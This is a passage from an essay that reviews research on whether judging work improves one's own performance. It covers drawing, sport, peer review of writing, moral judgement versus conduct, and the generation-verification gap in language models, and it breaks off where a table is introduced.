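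Conroy and colleagues (2009) dispute the evidence, arguing that many of the errors come from how researchers set up the tests. They argue that children interpret pronouns much better when the story makes another character a natural candidate for "him". If they are right, children's comprehension lags less than the tests suggest.

### Drawing, and the illusion of learning by watching

Most adults can recognise a poor likeness, but few can draw a good one. In *Why can't most people draw what they see?* (1997), Dale Cohen and Susan Bennett concluded that the main cause is misperceiving the object rather than a failure of execution. They also considered three other possible sources of error: choosing the wrong things to put on paper, poor control of the hand, and misperceiving one's own drawing. They ruled out poor hand control as the main cause because tracing also requires hand control, and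 people who traced photographs did well.

This is partly an argument by elimination, and misperception can explain drawing errors only if it affects the object more than the drawing. If people saw everything as too tall, they would see their drawings as too tall as well, and the two mistakes would cancel out. But knowing that a table top is rectangular, for example, may make it hard to notice how slanted it looks from a chair. A person can then judge likenesses well but misjudge the angles needed to draw one. Practice in seeing angles might correct this, but practice in criticising finished pictures would not necessarily do so.

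Watching experts seems to help even less. *Easier Seen Than Done* (Michael Kardas and Ed O'Brien, 2018) reports six experiments with 2,225 people. In one, people who watched a video of a skilled dart throw twenty times expected to score higher than people who watched it once, but they threw no better. The same happened with the moonwalk and a computer game. In another experiment, people who had watched someone juggle became less confident that they had learned anything once they held the pins. These results show that a feeling of having learned is poor evidence of transfer. They provide little evidence about longer judge-only training, because the viewers had only a few minutes with the videos, and nobody asked them to tell good throws from bad or corrected their verdicts.

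### Learning to judge by doing

Performers may judge better than people who only watch. In *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (2008), Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues showed films of free throws to ten Italian professionals, a group of five coaches and five sports journalists, and ten students who had never played. Half the throws went in. Each film stopped at one of ten points, some before the ball had left the shooter's hand, and the viewer answered "in", "out" or "I don't know". The table gives the results in percentages, with the last two columns calculated from the first two.

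| Viewers | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Correct among definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7 | 3.8 | 29.5 | 95 |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8 | 16.9 | 39.3 | 72 |
| Novices | 40.4 | 10.2 | 49.4 | 80 |

Coaches and journalists watched about eight hours of basketball a week but predicted the shots hardly better than novices. They gave more definite answers and got more of them wrong, although the difference in errors narrowly missed statistical significance. Watching may have made them more confident but no more skilled, like the people who had watched twenty dart throws.

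The players did better even when they could see only the shooter's body. To find out how, Aglioti and colleagues stimulated the viewers' motor cortex with magnetic pulses and measured the resulting twitches in the hand and forearm. A larger twitch means the brain is closer to moving that muscle. A muscle that moves the little finger twitched more during throws that were going to miss, but only in the players and only when the film stopped as the ball left the hand. At that moment, the angle of the shooter's little finger was the only measured difference between good and bad throws. The match between the viewer's muscle and the shooter's finger is striking, but it comes from ten players and one of several comparisons.

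The study does not show that playing caused the players' better judgement. People who read movement well may be more likely to become professionals. The coaches are also an awkward comparison, because they had played until about nine years earlier. If playing improves a person's ability to judge shots, the coaches should have kept some of that ability, unless it fades without practice.

Other experiments have not consistently found the players' early advantage. Li and Feng (2020), in *The effects of sport expertise and shot results*, tested 88 men and found that college and recreational players beat non-athletes only when the film showed the ball falling towards the basket. *The Effect of Judgement Bias on Cue Utilization for Shot Prediction* describes studies in which players did better only on throws that went in. A tendency to answer "in" would produce that pattern even if players were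 no better at judging shots. This bias may explain some of the advantage in less accomplished players, but it can't explain the results of the Italian professionals, who saw as many misses as successes and were wrong less than 4 percent of the time.

Training experiments can better separate the effects of doing from those of watching. In *Nonvisual motor training influences biological motion perception*, Casile and Giese (2006) blindfolded people and taught them an unfamiliar upper-body movement through spoken and physical guidance. Before and after the training, the learners tried to recognise walking patterns shown only as points of light on a moving body, one of which matched the movement they had learned. They became better at recognising that pattern in particular, although they had never seen themselves perform it, and those who performed it most accurately recognised it best. General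 practice at the test would have helped with the other patterns too, so this is good evidence that learning to produce a movement helps people judge it.

However, people can sometimes recognise a movement without being able to perform it. *Unconscious Effects of Action on Perception* (Halász and Cunnington, 2012) reviews research on apraxia, in which a stroke leaves people unable to carry out complex movements. Patients with worse movement tend to be worse at recognising movements, but some recognise them well despite their own difficulties.

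We can expect more transfer from doing to judging than from judging to doing. A player who misses sees the result and can compare it with how the throw felt, so practice in throwing includes practice in judging throws, while a spectator gets no practice in throwing. Doing does not always have this advantage, since the Spanish speakers who repeated syllables aloud during training learned to hear them less well than those who only listened.

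### Judges who never practise

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans developed the idea of interactional expertise. Collins himself could discuss gravitational-wave physics but not do it. They argue that people can acquire much of a field's judgement by talking with its practitioners for years, learning which claims practitioners take seriously and why, without doing any of the work. Collins and Evans think this ability allows managers of scientific projects, specialist journalists and some peer reviewers to do their jobs.

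They test it with an imitation game, in which a member of a group questions another member and an outsider pretending to belong, then tries to work out from the answers which is which. In an early version, Collins was the pretender, and nine gravitational-wave physicists compared his answers with those of a fellow physicist. Seven could not decide who was the physicist and two chose Collins. Collins, Evans and two colleagues also tried the game with colour-blind people, who have heard others talk about colour all their lives. They passed as having normal colour vision. People without absolute pitch, the rare ability to name a note on hearing it, were much less successful at pretending to have it, presumably because they had seldom heard anyone discuss what it is like. The contrast suggests that the successful pretenders relied on long exposure to conversation about the subject, and not just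 on quick thinking.

Passing shows that an outsider's answers sound right to insiders. A few undecided judges are weak evidence that the outsider knows as much as they do, because the questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference. The game also tests only what people can put into words. A colour-blind person who talks convincingly about red and green still can't sort red fruit from green by colour. Sports journalists could probably pass as basketball players in a typed conversation, but in the Italian experiment, journalists and coaches as a group were hardly better than novices at predicting whether a shot would go in.

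## Does judging other people's work improve one's own?

Judging other people's essays should improve a writer's own work if it sharpens their standard for good writing and they then apply that standard to their own drafts. A writer can compare a draft with the standard, revise it and compare again. This is mostly impossible in singing or sport, where a free throw, for example, is over in a second.

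### What a learner needs in order to revise

In *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems*, the education researcher Sadler (1989) asks why students often hardly improve even when they receive regular, accurate verdicts on their work. Sadler argues that learners must meet three conditions at once to improve. They need a concept of good work roughly like the teacher's, the ability to compare their own work with it while they are still producing it, and some ways of closing the gap. A grade alone provides none of these, and the comment "not coherent enough" helps only a student who knows what coherence means in that kind of essay.

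Sadler thinks students have to learn to judge work by judging many pieces alongside someone who already judges well, because experienced teachers cannot fully state what they know about quality. A list of criteria is not enough. Sadler found at least fifty published criteria for writing alone, from spelling to flair. Many of them overlap, and improving a draft on one can make it worse on another. Other students' work is good to practise on because it answers the same task and contains a wide range of faults, and because students are less defensive about it than about their own. It also shows them solutions they hadn't thought of, though they could get that benefit just by reading.

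Sadler did not think good judgement was enough to produce good work, and quoted the eighteenth-century poet William Shenstone: "Every good poet includes a critick; the reverse will not hold." A student may recognise the theme of a novel once somebody has named it, but be unable to find the theme of an unfamiliar one.

The first half of that line is too strong as a general claim about learning. The simulated robot learned a backflip without a standard of its own, because people judged its attempts and it could keep trying. Sadler's conditions make more sense for learners who must eventually improve without someone else marking every attempt, and Sadler wanted teaching to produce that independence.

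*Developing evaluative judgement* (Tai et al., 2018) defines evaluative judgement as the ability to decide how good a piece of work is, whether one's own or somebody else's, and proposes that universities make it a goal. A person can be much better at judging one than the other. *Understanding the benefits of providing peer feedback* (Patchan and Schunn, 2015) explains that writers often miss errors in their own text because they mentally correct them as they read.

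### Reviewing, reading and being reviewed

In most classes that use peer review, students both give and receive comments, so any improvement could come from either. Lundstrom (2006), in *Teaching Writing Through Peer Revising and Reviewing*, separated the two with 91 students in nine English classes at Brigham Young University. (Lundstrom and Wendy Baker published the study in 2009.) Students in four classes practised giving feedback by reading sample essays by students at their own level and writing suggestions in the margins, such as how to improve the thesis statement. Students in the other five read the same essays with suggestions already in the margins, and used them to rewrite the essays. Everyone wrote a thirty-minute essay before and after the course, and trained raters scored the essays.

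Among the beginners, the givers improved more, especially in organisation, development and coherence. This is surprising because the other group spent its sessions rewriting, which sounds like better practice for writing. Both groups read the same essays, so exposure to examples can't easily explain the difference. But the beginners' result comes from only four classes, two in each group, so some of the difference may be due to the teachers.

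Among the intermediate students, givers and receivers improved by similar amounts. Lundstrom and Baker suspected that many of these students had already benefited from peer review in earlier courses, so they looked separately at those taking their first English course in the United States. In that group, the givers did better. The blog post *How does giving comments in peer assessment affect students? (Part 3)* objects that this assumes nobody does peer review outside the United States. The researchers also made this comparison after seeing the main result, so it deserves less weight.

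*Learning by reviewing* (Cho and MacArthur, 2011) reports a better-controlled experiment on whether reviewing papers improves students' writing more than just reading them. Cho and MacArthur randomly assigned 61 undergraduates to three groups. The first rated and commented on other students' papers, the second read the same papers without commenting, and the third did neither. Everyone then wrote a paper of the same type on a different topic. The reviewers wrote better papers than both other groups.

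According to Patchan and Schunn, the readers had also learned to use the scoring guide and had to reread the papers until time was up. So the reviewers' advantage did not come from seeing more examples, knowing the criteria or spending longer on the task. However, people who read the same paper over and over may stop paying attention. Patchan and Schunn suggest a related explanation, that the readers were trying to understand the papers rather than evaluate them. Someone reading only for meaning works around a clumsy sentence and forgets it.

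Giving a verdict may be the least useful part of reviewing. Patchan and Schunn describe experiments in which some students only rated other people's work while others also wrote comments. The commenters later did better than the raters, who sometimes did no better than students who had not reviewed anything. To write a useful comment, a student has to find a problem, work out what kind it is and think of a solution, as a writer does when revising a draft. On this account, reviewing helps because it includes part of the work of producing, so its benefits are weaker evidence that judging alone improves one's own work. The distinction also matters for language models, since developers can train them to write critiques as well as to give scores.

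In Cho and MacArthur's reviewing group, students who pointed out more problems and suggested more solutions also wrote better papers. This fits the explanation, but good writers probably notice more problems anyway. Patchan and Schunn's study of 186 psychology students found that weaker reviewers gave more praise, while stronger ones described more problems and offered more solutions. The students who most need practice in diagnosing problems may therefore get the least, unless the teacher specifically asks them to do it.

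Lundstrom's students worked on sample essays, and Wu and Schunn (2021) call the conditions in both experiments somewhat artificial. *Peer feedback on academic writing* (Huisman, 2018) describes a test in an ordinary Dutch university course. Students drafted an essay that counted towards their grade, then either commented on another student's draft or received comments on their own, and then revised. The 46 who gave comments improved about as much as the 37 who received them. But no group revised without giving or receiving comments, so some or all of the improvement may have come from revising alone.

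Students may also learn from reviewing by comparing the other essay with the one they have just written. When Nicol, Thomson and Breslin asked engineering students what they thought about while reviewing, most described making this comparison. *Making internal feedback explicit* builds on that finding with a study of accounting students, who reviewed three essays and wrote down after each what they had learned about their own. Their notes became more detailed with each essay, and matched or went beyond the comments their teacher would have given. The comments they then received from other students added little, though these always came last, when there was less left to notice.

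The study had no control group, and students who notice a fault may not fix it. Comparison with an existing draft also can't fully explain Cho and MacArthur's result, because their reviewers did better on a paper they had not yet written. Still, comparison probably matters a lot when students are about to revise. *Interactive learning through web-mediated peer review of student science reports* found, in an experiment with 77 science students, that those who took part in any form of peer review made more revisions than those who reviewed only their own reports. This suggests that rereading one's own draft is a poor way to discover what to change, though the additional revisions were not necessarily improvements.

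### The average effect in classrooms

In a meta-analysis of 54 controlled studies, peer assessment raised academic performance by 0.31 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.18 to 0.44). That would move an average student to about the 62nd percentile. The gain was similar whether the comparison group had no assessment (0.31) or assessment by a teacher (0.28). Compared with students who assessed themselves, the gain was 0.23 and not statistically significant.

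These figures are weak evidence about the effect of judging alone, because students in nearly all the studies both gave and received assessments, and too few studies separated the two roles for a useful comparison. Most studies also assigned whole classes to each condition, and almost none allowed for this in the analysis, so chance differences between classes could be mistaken for an effect of the method. In the studies that randomly assigned individual students, the gain was 0.21 and not distinguishable from zero.

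*The impact of formative peer feedback on higher education students' academic writing*, which pooled 24 studies, reports a much larger gain of 0.91 over students who had no feedback. The interval runs from 0.41 to 1.42, so the true average could be less than half of 0.91. When peer feedback is compared with self-assessment, the gain is 0.33, much closer to the other meta-analysis's figure. A comparison with students who do nothing extra also includes the benefit of spending more time on the task, so 0.33 is a better guide to what other people's work adds.

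Students' marks for each other correlate with their teachers' marks at between 0.6 and 0.7. Many students therefore already have something like the shared standard that Sadler considered essential, at least when they mark other people's work, but they often lack the habit of applying it. Patchan and Schunn cite an experiment by Wallace and Hayes in which students who received eight minutes of instruction on revising a whole text, not just its sentences, made significantly more large-scale revisions than students who received none. Eight minutes is too short to learn to write, so the students must already have been able to make such changes but not thought of them as part of revising.

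### Reading code and writing it

Programming teachers similarly ask whether students should learn to read code before they write it. Raymond Lister, Mike Lopez and colleagues compared beginners' skills in tracing, explaining and writing programs. Tracing means working through a program by hand to find its output. Explaining means saying what the program is for, such as checking whether a list is in order. These two skills are not quite the same as judging, because the student says what the code does rather than whether it is good, but checking a program requires both.

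In a 2008 study by Lopez, Whalley, Robbins and Lister, students' marks for tracing and explaining code together accounted for 46 percent of the variation in their marks for writing it. A year later, Lister, Fidge and Teague reported that students who could not trace code usually could not explain it, and that those who wrote code reasonably well could usually do both. Many teachers take these results to mean that learning to read code comes before learning to write it.

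Few students wrote well but traced badly, as we would expect if writing requires tracing. This pattern is more informative than a simple correlation, but it would also appear if both skills depended on one general ability and the writing questions demanded more of it. In that case, practice in tracing might do nothing for writing, and using easier writing questions and harder tracing questions would reverse the apparent order. To find out whether tracing helps, teachers would have to give extra tracing practice to a random half of a class and then test everyone's writing.

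### Do judging and producing need the same knowledge?

If judging and producing draw on the same knowledge, people who do poor work will also be poor at noticing it. Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued this in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). They gave the example of grammar, where a person needs the same rules to write a correct sentence and to recognise an incorrect one. In their tests of humour, logic and grammar, students in the bottom quarter scored on average around the 12th percentile but placed themselves around the 60th. This overestimation became known as the Dunning–Kruger effect.

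Much of that difference could arise even if poor performers had as much insight as everyone else. Suppose nobody has any idea how well they did, and everyone guesses the 65th percentile because most people think they are a little above average. The bottom quarter, whose true average is the 12.5th percentile, will overestimate by more than fifty points, and the top quarter will underestimate by more than twenty. Noise in the test adds to this, since the bottom quarter includes some able people who scored below their usual level. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller made this criticism in 2002, and found that correcting for noise removed most of the evidence that poor performers have less insight. Burson, Larrick and Klayman later showed that on difficult tasks the best performers can misjudge their own rank the most.

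Dunning, Kruger and colleagues replied in 2008 that in their own data, correcting for noise reduced the overestimates only slightly. In 2021, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths tested thousands of people online and compared statistical models of their self-estimates. In the best-fitting model, poor performers are worse at telling whether an answer is right. So the effect is probably real, though the famous graph exaggerates it.

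Kruger and Dunning gave 140 students ten logic problems, then taught half the students how to solve such problems while the rest did an unrelated task. Before the lesson, the weakest students in the trained group thought they had solved 5.3 of the problems. Afterwards, they looked back at the same answers and lowered their estimate to 1.0, which was much closer to the truth. The untrained students' estimates did not become more accurate. Because the weakest students had solved hardly any problems, a general loss of confidence would also have made their estimates more accurate. Even at face value, the experiment shows that learning to produce right answers helps people judge them, whereas peer review relies on judging work to help people produce it.

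In another experiment, closer to peer review, Kruger and Dunning asked the best and worst scorers on the grammar test to mark five other students' answers some weeks later, and then to rate themselves again. The best scorers realised they had done better than they had thought. The worst scorers marked less accurately and did not lower their opinion of themselves, even though they had just seen better work than their own. Nobody told them which marks were wrong, so they had little chance to learn, whereas Sadler wanted students to judge under the guidance of someone who could correct them.

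### When better judgement has something to work on

A simple model makes clear what else a learner needs. Suppose a writer produces *k* versions of a paragraph and keeps the one that seems best. If quality and judgement both follow bell curves, the expected improvement over a randomly chosen version is

gain = *r* × *m* × *SD*

where *r* is the correlation between the writer's judgement and true quality, *SD* is how much the versions vary in quality, and *m* depends only on the number of versions. It is 0 for one version, 0.56 for two and 1.03 for four. With four versions, a writer whose judgement improves from *r* = 0.3 to *r* = 0.6 doubles the gain from 0.31 to 0.62 standard deviations.

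But *r* is multiplied by the other two terms, so better judgement doesn't help someone who writes only one version, or whose versions are all equally bad. P13, the Brazilian boy with the perfect ear, may have had no good attempts at the sound to choose from. Real writers can do better than the model predicts because they also use what they notice to decide what to try next, though they still have to know how to make the change. Improvement also depends on their *r* for their own drafts, which may be much lower than their *r* when marking someone else's.

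## Moral judgement and moral conduct in people

In moral choices the better option is usually available, whereas a writer may have no good draft to choose from. Someone tempted to lie can tell the truth, and someone in a canteen queue can order the vegetarian dish. The Brazilian boy P13 had nothing to gain from mispronouncing *caro*, whereas a student who copies a neighbour's answers does so for the marks and could easily have left the answers alone.

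Psychologists use the term "judgement-action gap" for cases where a person judges an option wrong and then takes it. *Bridging the Divide*, a paper on academic dishonesty, describes many students who cheat even though they believe cheating is wrong. Some good conduct takes skill, such as calming a frightened patient, but much of the research concerns acts that almost anyone could perform, so people who don't perform them may lack motive rather than skill.

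### How closely moral reasoning and conduct go together

Much of this research uses tests based on the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. Kohlberg asked people about dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife, and scored their reasons. He described six stages of reasoning, from avoiding punishment, through respecting society's rules, to following universal principles of justice. Two people who reach the same verdict can get different scores, so these tests don't quite measure the ability to tell right from wrong.

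Augusto Blasi's review *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980) covered studies that compared moral reasoning with delinquency, honesty, altruism, conformity and other conduct. Blasi concluded that the evidence on the whole supported a link between reasoning and conduct, with qualifications in each area. In ten of fifteen studies of delinquency, for example, young offenders reasoned at a lower stage than other adolescents. But the offenders may have had less schooling, which would make it harder for them to explain their reasons to an interviewer.

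People's moral judgement predicts their moral behaviour fairly weakly. *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action* (Jordan, 2007) cites Blasi and a later study for an estimate that moral judgement explains 10 to 15 percent of the variation in moral behaviour, or a correlation of 0.32 to 0.39. A later meta-analysis, *Association between Moral Reasoning and Moral Behavior* (Wu and Liu, 2014), pooled 50 studies of 16,738 people and found smaller correlations of 0.24 with moral behaviour and −0.19 with immoral behaviour, or about 6 and 4 percent of the variation. Part of the weakness may come from measurement, since whether someone cheats on one occasion is a poor measure of how honest they generally are.

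In an experiment by McNamee, participants met a person in distress whom they could help only by disrupting the experiment. According to *Dynamic complexity of moral motivation*, 57 percent did not help, yet 72 percent said in an interview afterwards that helping was right. Since only 43 percent helped, at least 29 percent of the participants failed to do what they called right. People at higher stages of moral judgement helped more often, although people at all stages tended to agree that helping was right. Kohlberg's explanation, as Lourenço (2013) describes it in *Why be moral?*, is that after judging an act to be right, people must also conclude that they themselves are responsible for doing it, and people at higher stages do this more often.

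*Dynamic complexity of moral motivation* offers another interpretation, that those who walked past thought at the time that not helping was right. If so, their conduct matched their judgement when they acted, and they changed their minds before the interview. McNamee's figures can't rule this out. Asking people beforehand whether they should help would show what they thought, but might also change what they did.

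People's moral judgements differ somewhat from their choices even when the questions are hypothetical. *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas* describes an experiment in which 240 people considered 24 dilemmas and answered either "Is it acceptable to…?" or "Would you do…?" Their closeness to the potential victim affected what they said they would do more than what they called acceptable.

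### Noticing, judging, wanting and carrying through

James Rest, a psychologist influenced by Kohlberg, thought moral action had four components. A person has to notice that a situation raises a moral issue, judge what would be right, want to do it more than they want the alternatives, and have the persistence to carry it through.

Jordan gives an example in which noticing seems to have failed. In the 1970s, a recall coordinator at Ford reviewed evidence that the Ford Pinto caught fire when another car hit it from behind, including photographs of a burnt-out car in which several people had died. He voted against a recall. He later wrote that when he started the job, his concern for human life would wake him at night, but that it faded as he worked there.

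A test of moral judgement presents an ethical issue and asks for a verdict, so people taking it have little need to notice the issue themselves, as they usually must in real situations. When Lind and colleagues showed people a television news story about a hit-and-run accident and asked open questions about it, viewers mentioned on average fewer than four of the eleven ethical issues in how the journalists had reported it. Among first-year dental students, the ability to notice ethical issues correlated with moral judgement at 0.51, but among third-year students the correlation was only 0.24 and not statistically significant. A course that improves moral judgement may therefore do little to improve people's ability to notice ethical issues.

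If good conduct requires all four components, improving only one has a limited effect. Suppose a person succeeds at each component 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. They will do the right thing 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41 percent of the time, and perfect judgement would raise this only to 51 percent. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* notes that, on Rest's account, judgement and action should correlate positively but weakly. Rest did not think the components occurred in a fixed order, and they are not really independent. For example, someone who doesn't want the trouble of helping may be less likely to notice that someone needs help.

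Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior?*, pooled 111 studies of moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's sense of self. Its correlation with moral behaviour was 0.22, no better than that of other psychological measures, though one might expect a measure of motive to predict conduct better than a measure of reasoning does. This is weak evidence against the importance of motive, because most of these studies asked people how much they cared about being honest or kind, and people may flatter themselves when they answer.

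### Do ethics professors behave better?

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found in a series of studies that ethics professors behaved no better, on the whole, than other professors, which suggests that practice in moral reasoning does not greatly improve conduct. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) summarises the studies. They compared the two groups on giving to charity, donating blood and organs, answering students' emails, keeping in touch with their mothers, littering, stealing library books, being rude at conferences and, in 1930s Germany, joining the Nazi party.

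Stated views and conduct differed most clearly on eating meat. Philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to say it was morally bad, but they reported eating meat at about the same rate.

Some of these results, including the one on meat, depend on what professors said about themselves. If ethicists were more embarrassed about eating meat, they may have under-reported it, and the true gap between their views and their diet would be larger. They could also look worse than they were if they answered more honestly than their colleagues. But self-report can't explain everything, since party membership, for example, was on record.

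The comparison group is a more serious problem. Other professors are a fair comparison in some respects, since they have similar incomes, education and social surroundings, but nobody knows how the ethicists would have behaved without studying ethics. Perhaps people who find it hard to behave well are drawn to the subject. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias has suggested that whatever change philosophy can bring may already have happened when the professors were students. These studies therefore provide little evidence about transfer. Testing for it requires comparing people who receive the teaching with similar people who don't.

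### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

Few researchers had tested whether ethics teaching changes actual conduct. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, found two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of donations to student charities. The four studies suggested that ethics teaching had no overall effect, but they were too few to settle the matter.

*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports a later, much larger experiment in four philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half the discussion groups studied the ethics of eating meat. Students read a ten-page article by James Rachels, which argues that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed it for fifty minutes and could also watch an eleven-minute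 film with footage from factory farms. The other groups did the same with an article and film on giving to charity. Of the 1,332 students enrolled, 1,143 attended and stayed in the analysis.

The three researchers disagreed about what would happen. Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, who is well known for arguing against eating meat, expected students to buy less of it. Schwitzgebel expected students' opinions to change but not their purchases, as his work on professors suggested.

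About a week later, 43 percent of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of those who had studied charity. On the full seven-point scale, the difference was 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 students who paid with their student cards. Purchases changed too, contrary to Schwitzgebel's prediction.

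The table combines these results with those of a 2019 follow-up. Larger purchases are those of at least $4.99, which leaves out most small snacks and drinks.

| Percentage containing meat | Meat-ethics students, before | After | Comparison group, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, all purchases | 28 | 25 | 28 | 29 |
| First experiment, larger purchases | 52 | 45 | 52 | 52 |
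| Follow-up, all purchases | 30 | 23 | 31 | 30 |
| Follow-up, larger purchases | 51 | 42 | 52 | 53 |

Purchases by the same student tend to be alike, so 13,642 receipts are weaker evidence than purchases by 13,642 different people would be. In an analysis that allowed for this, and for general differences between the groups and over time, the teaching multiplied the odds of meat in a larger purchase by 0.72 (95 percent interval 0.54 to 0.97). For all purchases the figure was 0.82, and the interval just included 1, or no effect. The reduction lasted at least several weeks and seems to have been spread over many students, since only one showed clear signs of having become a vegetarian.

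These findings call for caution. Assignment was only partly random, because the researchers could not fully control which groups students joined. The teaching assistants also chose their topic, and all those who taught the meat classes were vegetarians. The researchers originally planned to measure food choice with a $10 restaurant voucher. In both groups, only 10 percent of the students who used it chose a vegetarian or vegan meal. Only a third of students used the voucher, so this result does not rule out an effect as large as the one in the receipts. But the researchers added the receipts later and did not register that analysis in advance.

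They did register the main analyses for the follow-up, in which 730 students read the same article and discussed it. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 percent, and purchases fell again. However, receipts were available for only 113 of the students, and the comparison group was 226 students not taking the courses, so assignment was not random. Jalil and colleagues found a smaller decline, from about 58 to 54 percent, after teaching economics students about the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet. Together, the three studies make a real effect likely, at least among students in southern California.

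The effect may not extend to other moral topics. In the first experiment, students who had read Singer's argument against spending on luxuries were less inclined to say they would avoid such spending than students who had read about meat. The argument may have annoyed them or made them realise how much they would have to give up. *The Behavioral Impact of Moral Appeals* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether moral appeals change behaviour.

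### Did better judgement cause the change?

The classes differed from strict judge-only training because nobody corrected the students' verdicts and the teaching included more than arguments. In Scientific American, Schwitzgebel guessed that social influence from classmates and teaching assistants mattered most, followed by the film and then rational argument. Cokelet and Singer thought reason might have played a larger part.

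The follow-up tested some of these possibilities. Half the classes watched the film, but their opinions changed no more than those of the other half. Meat fell from 30 to 21 percent of purchases among students whose classes watched the film, and from 30 to 25 percent among the rest. The film may therefore have affected what students bought without affecting their opinions, but the numbers were too small to establish that it made any difference. The teaching assistants' diets seemed to matter little. Meat's share of purchases fell from 30 to 23 percent among students with vegetarian assistants and from 28 to 23 percent among those with non-vegetarian assistants.

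In the first experiment, opinion after the class correlated with meat purchases at only −0.13. In the follow-up, after the teaching, meat appeared in 35 percent of larger purchases by students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, and in 50 percent of those by students who did not. If this 15-point difference was entirely due to their opinions, the 17-point rise in agreement that the teaching produced should have reduced meat purchases by 0.17 × 15, or about 2.6 points, but they fell by about 9. This rough estimate probably understates the role of opinion, because it ignores students who became more convinced without changing sides, but it suggests that something else contributed.

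Some students may already have thought that eating meat was wrong and only then decided to act on it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that a student might leave the class with a specific plan, such as choosing the vegetarian option at lunch the next day. The teaching would then have improved motivation or follow-through more than judgement. At the end of each follow-up class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. A third of those who answered the later questionnaire said they had made the pledge and kept it.

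Conduct can also influence judgement. Someone who enjoys meat has a reason to find the arguments against it unconvincing, and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral reasoning often justifies conclusions people have already reached. Jean Piaget, who studied how children play marbles, thought that moral understanding lags behind practice. Rationalisation could produce the weak correlations that Blasi and later researchers found, even if judgement did not influence conduct. It explains the teaching experiments less well, because many students changed their opinion within days while hardly any gave up meat.

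Or people may take both their opinions and their conduct from those around them. In the follow-up, the share of students who pledged ranged from 5 percent in one discussion group to 79 percent in another, although all had read the same article. One teaching assistant reported that a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. Social influence could also explain why students changed when ethics professors apparently don't. A student may discover in class that other students disapprove of eating meat, whereas a professor persuaded by an argument still has lunch with the same colleagues. An experiment could separate the influence of the article from that of classmates by giving every student the same article to read alone and telling only a random half what their classmates thought of it.

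## How large the gap between generating and verifying is in language models

Researchers can compare producing and judging much more closely in a language model than in a person. A model can answer the same question a hundred times, with no memory of its earlier answers, and then mark each answer right or wrong. If it marks them well, the answers it accepts will be better on average than the full set, and this improvement is called the generation-verification gap.

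### What the gap measures

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the gap for a generator *f* and a verifier *g*, which can be the same model:

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*[*w*(*û*)]) − *J*(*f*)

*J*(*f*) is the average quality of the generator's responses, such as the share of its maths answers that are right. *û* is the score the verifier gives a response, and *w* turns that score into a weight. *f*[*w*(*û*)] is the generator's distribution after multiplying the probability of each response by its weight and rescaling the results to add up to 1. In the simplest case, accepted responses have a weight of 1 and rejected ones 0, so the gap is the average quality of the accepted responses minus the average quality of all responses.

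Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right 40 times. It then checks its answers and accepts 90 percent of the right ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones. It has accepted 36 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so 67 percent of the accepted answers are right, compared with 40 percent of all its answers, a gap of 27 points.

Now suppose the model accepts 90 percent of its right answers and 90 percent of its wrong ones. It accepts 36 right answers and 54 wrong ones, so 40 percent of the accepted answers are right, the same as before it marked them, and the gap has disappeared. A test that showed the model only right answers would still make it look like an excellent judge, because it accepts nine in ten of them.

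Filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by the rate at which the model accepts right answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. In the first case the odds were 40 to 60 and this ratio was 3, which gives odds of 2 to 1. If a model accepts wrong answers more readily than right ones, the ratio is below 1 and filtering lowers accuracy. The overall accuracy of the verdicts can also mislead. A model that answers correctly 95 percent of the time and accepts everything gives the correct verdict 95 percent of the time, but its gap is zero because filtering removes nothing.

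Filtering also needs some variety in a model's answers to the same question. If the model gets the same 40 questions out of 100 right on every attempt, marking its answers can't help.

### Where models have a gap

Song and colleagues measured the gap in pretrained models that had no further training. Each model answered every question 128 times and marked each answer once. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, medium-sized and large models had gaps of a few percentage points, at least when they wrote out their reasons before giving a verdict. The smallest models had a zero or negative gap with nearly every marking method, even though they got a fair number of answers right.

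Song and colleagues found no trend towards bigger gaps in bigger models. A model that is already right 99 percent of the time can gain at most one percentage point, and its few mistakes are probably subtle. They therefore calculated a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the distance between the model's average score and a perfect one. Going from 40 to 50 percent closes a sixth of that distance, while going from 90 to 95 closes half of it. With some methods of checking answers, the relative gap rose steadily with the amount of pretraining computation. Song and colleagues suspect that the relationship is logarithmic, so that each tenfold increase in computation adds about the same amount to the relative gap. With these methods, checking therefore removed a larger share of the errors in models with more pretraining, but did not necessarily add more right answers.

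The gap depends on the generator as well as the verifier. When different sizes of the model Qwen-2 checked each other's answers to word problems, the version with 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) raised the accuracy of the 0.5-billion version by 21.6 points, but its own by only 2.3. The small version lowered the large one's accuracy by 3.1 points. A stronger model finds mistakes more reliably, but its own mistakes are harder to find, so these two effects partly cancel out when it checks its own work.

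The gap also depends on the task. The table shows Qwen-2's results on trivia questions and four-by-four sudoku puzzles. Accuracy is in percent and the gap is in percentage points.

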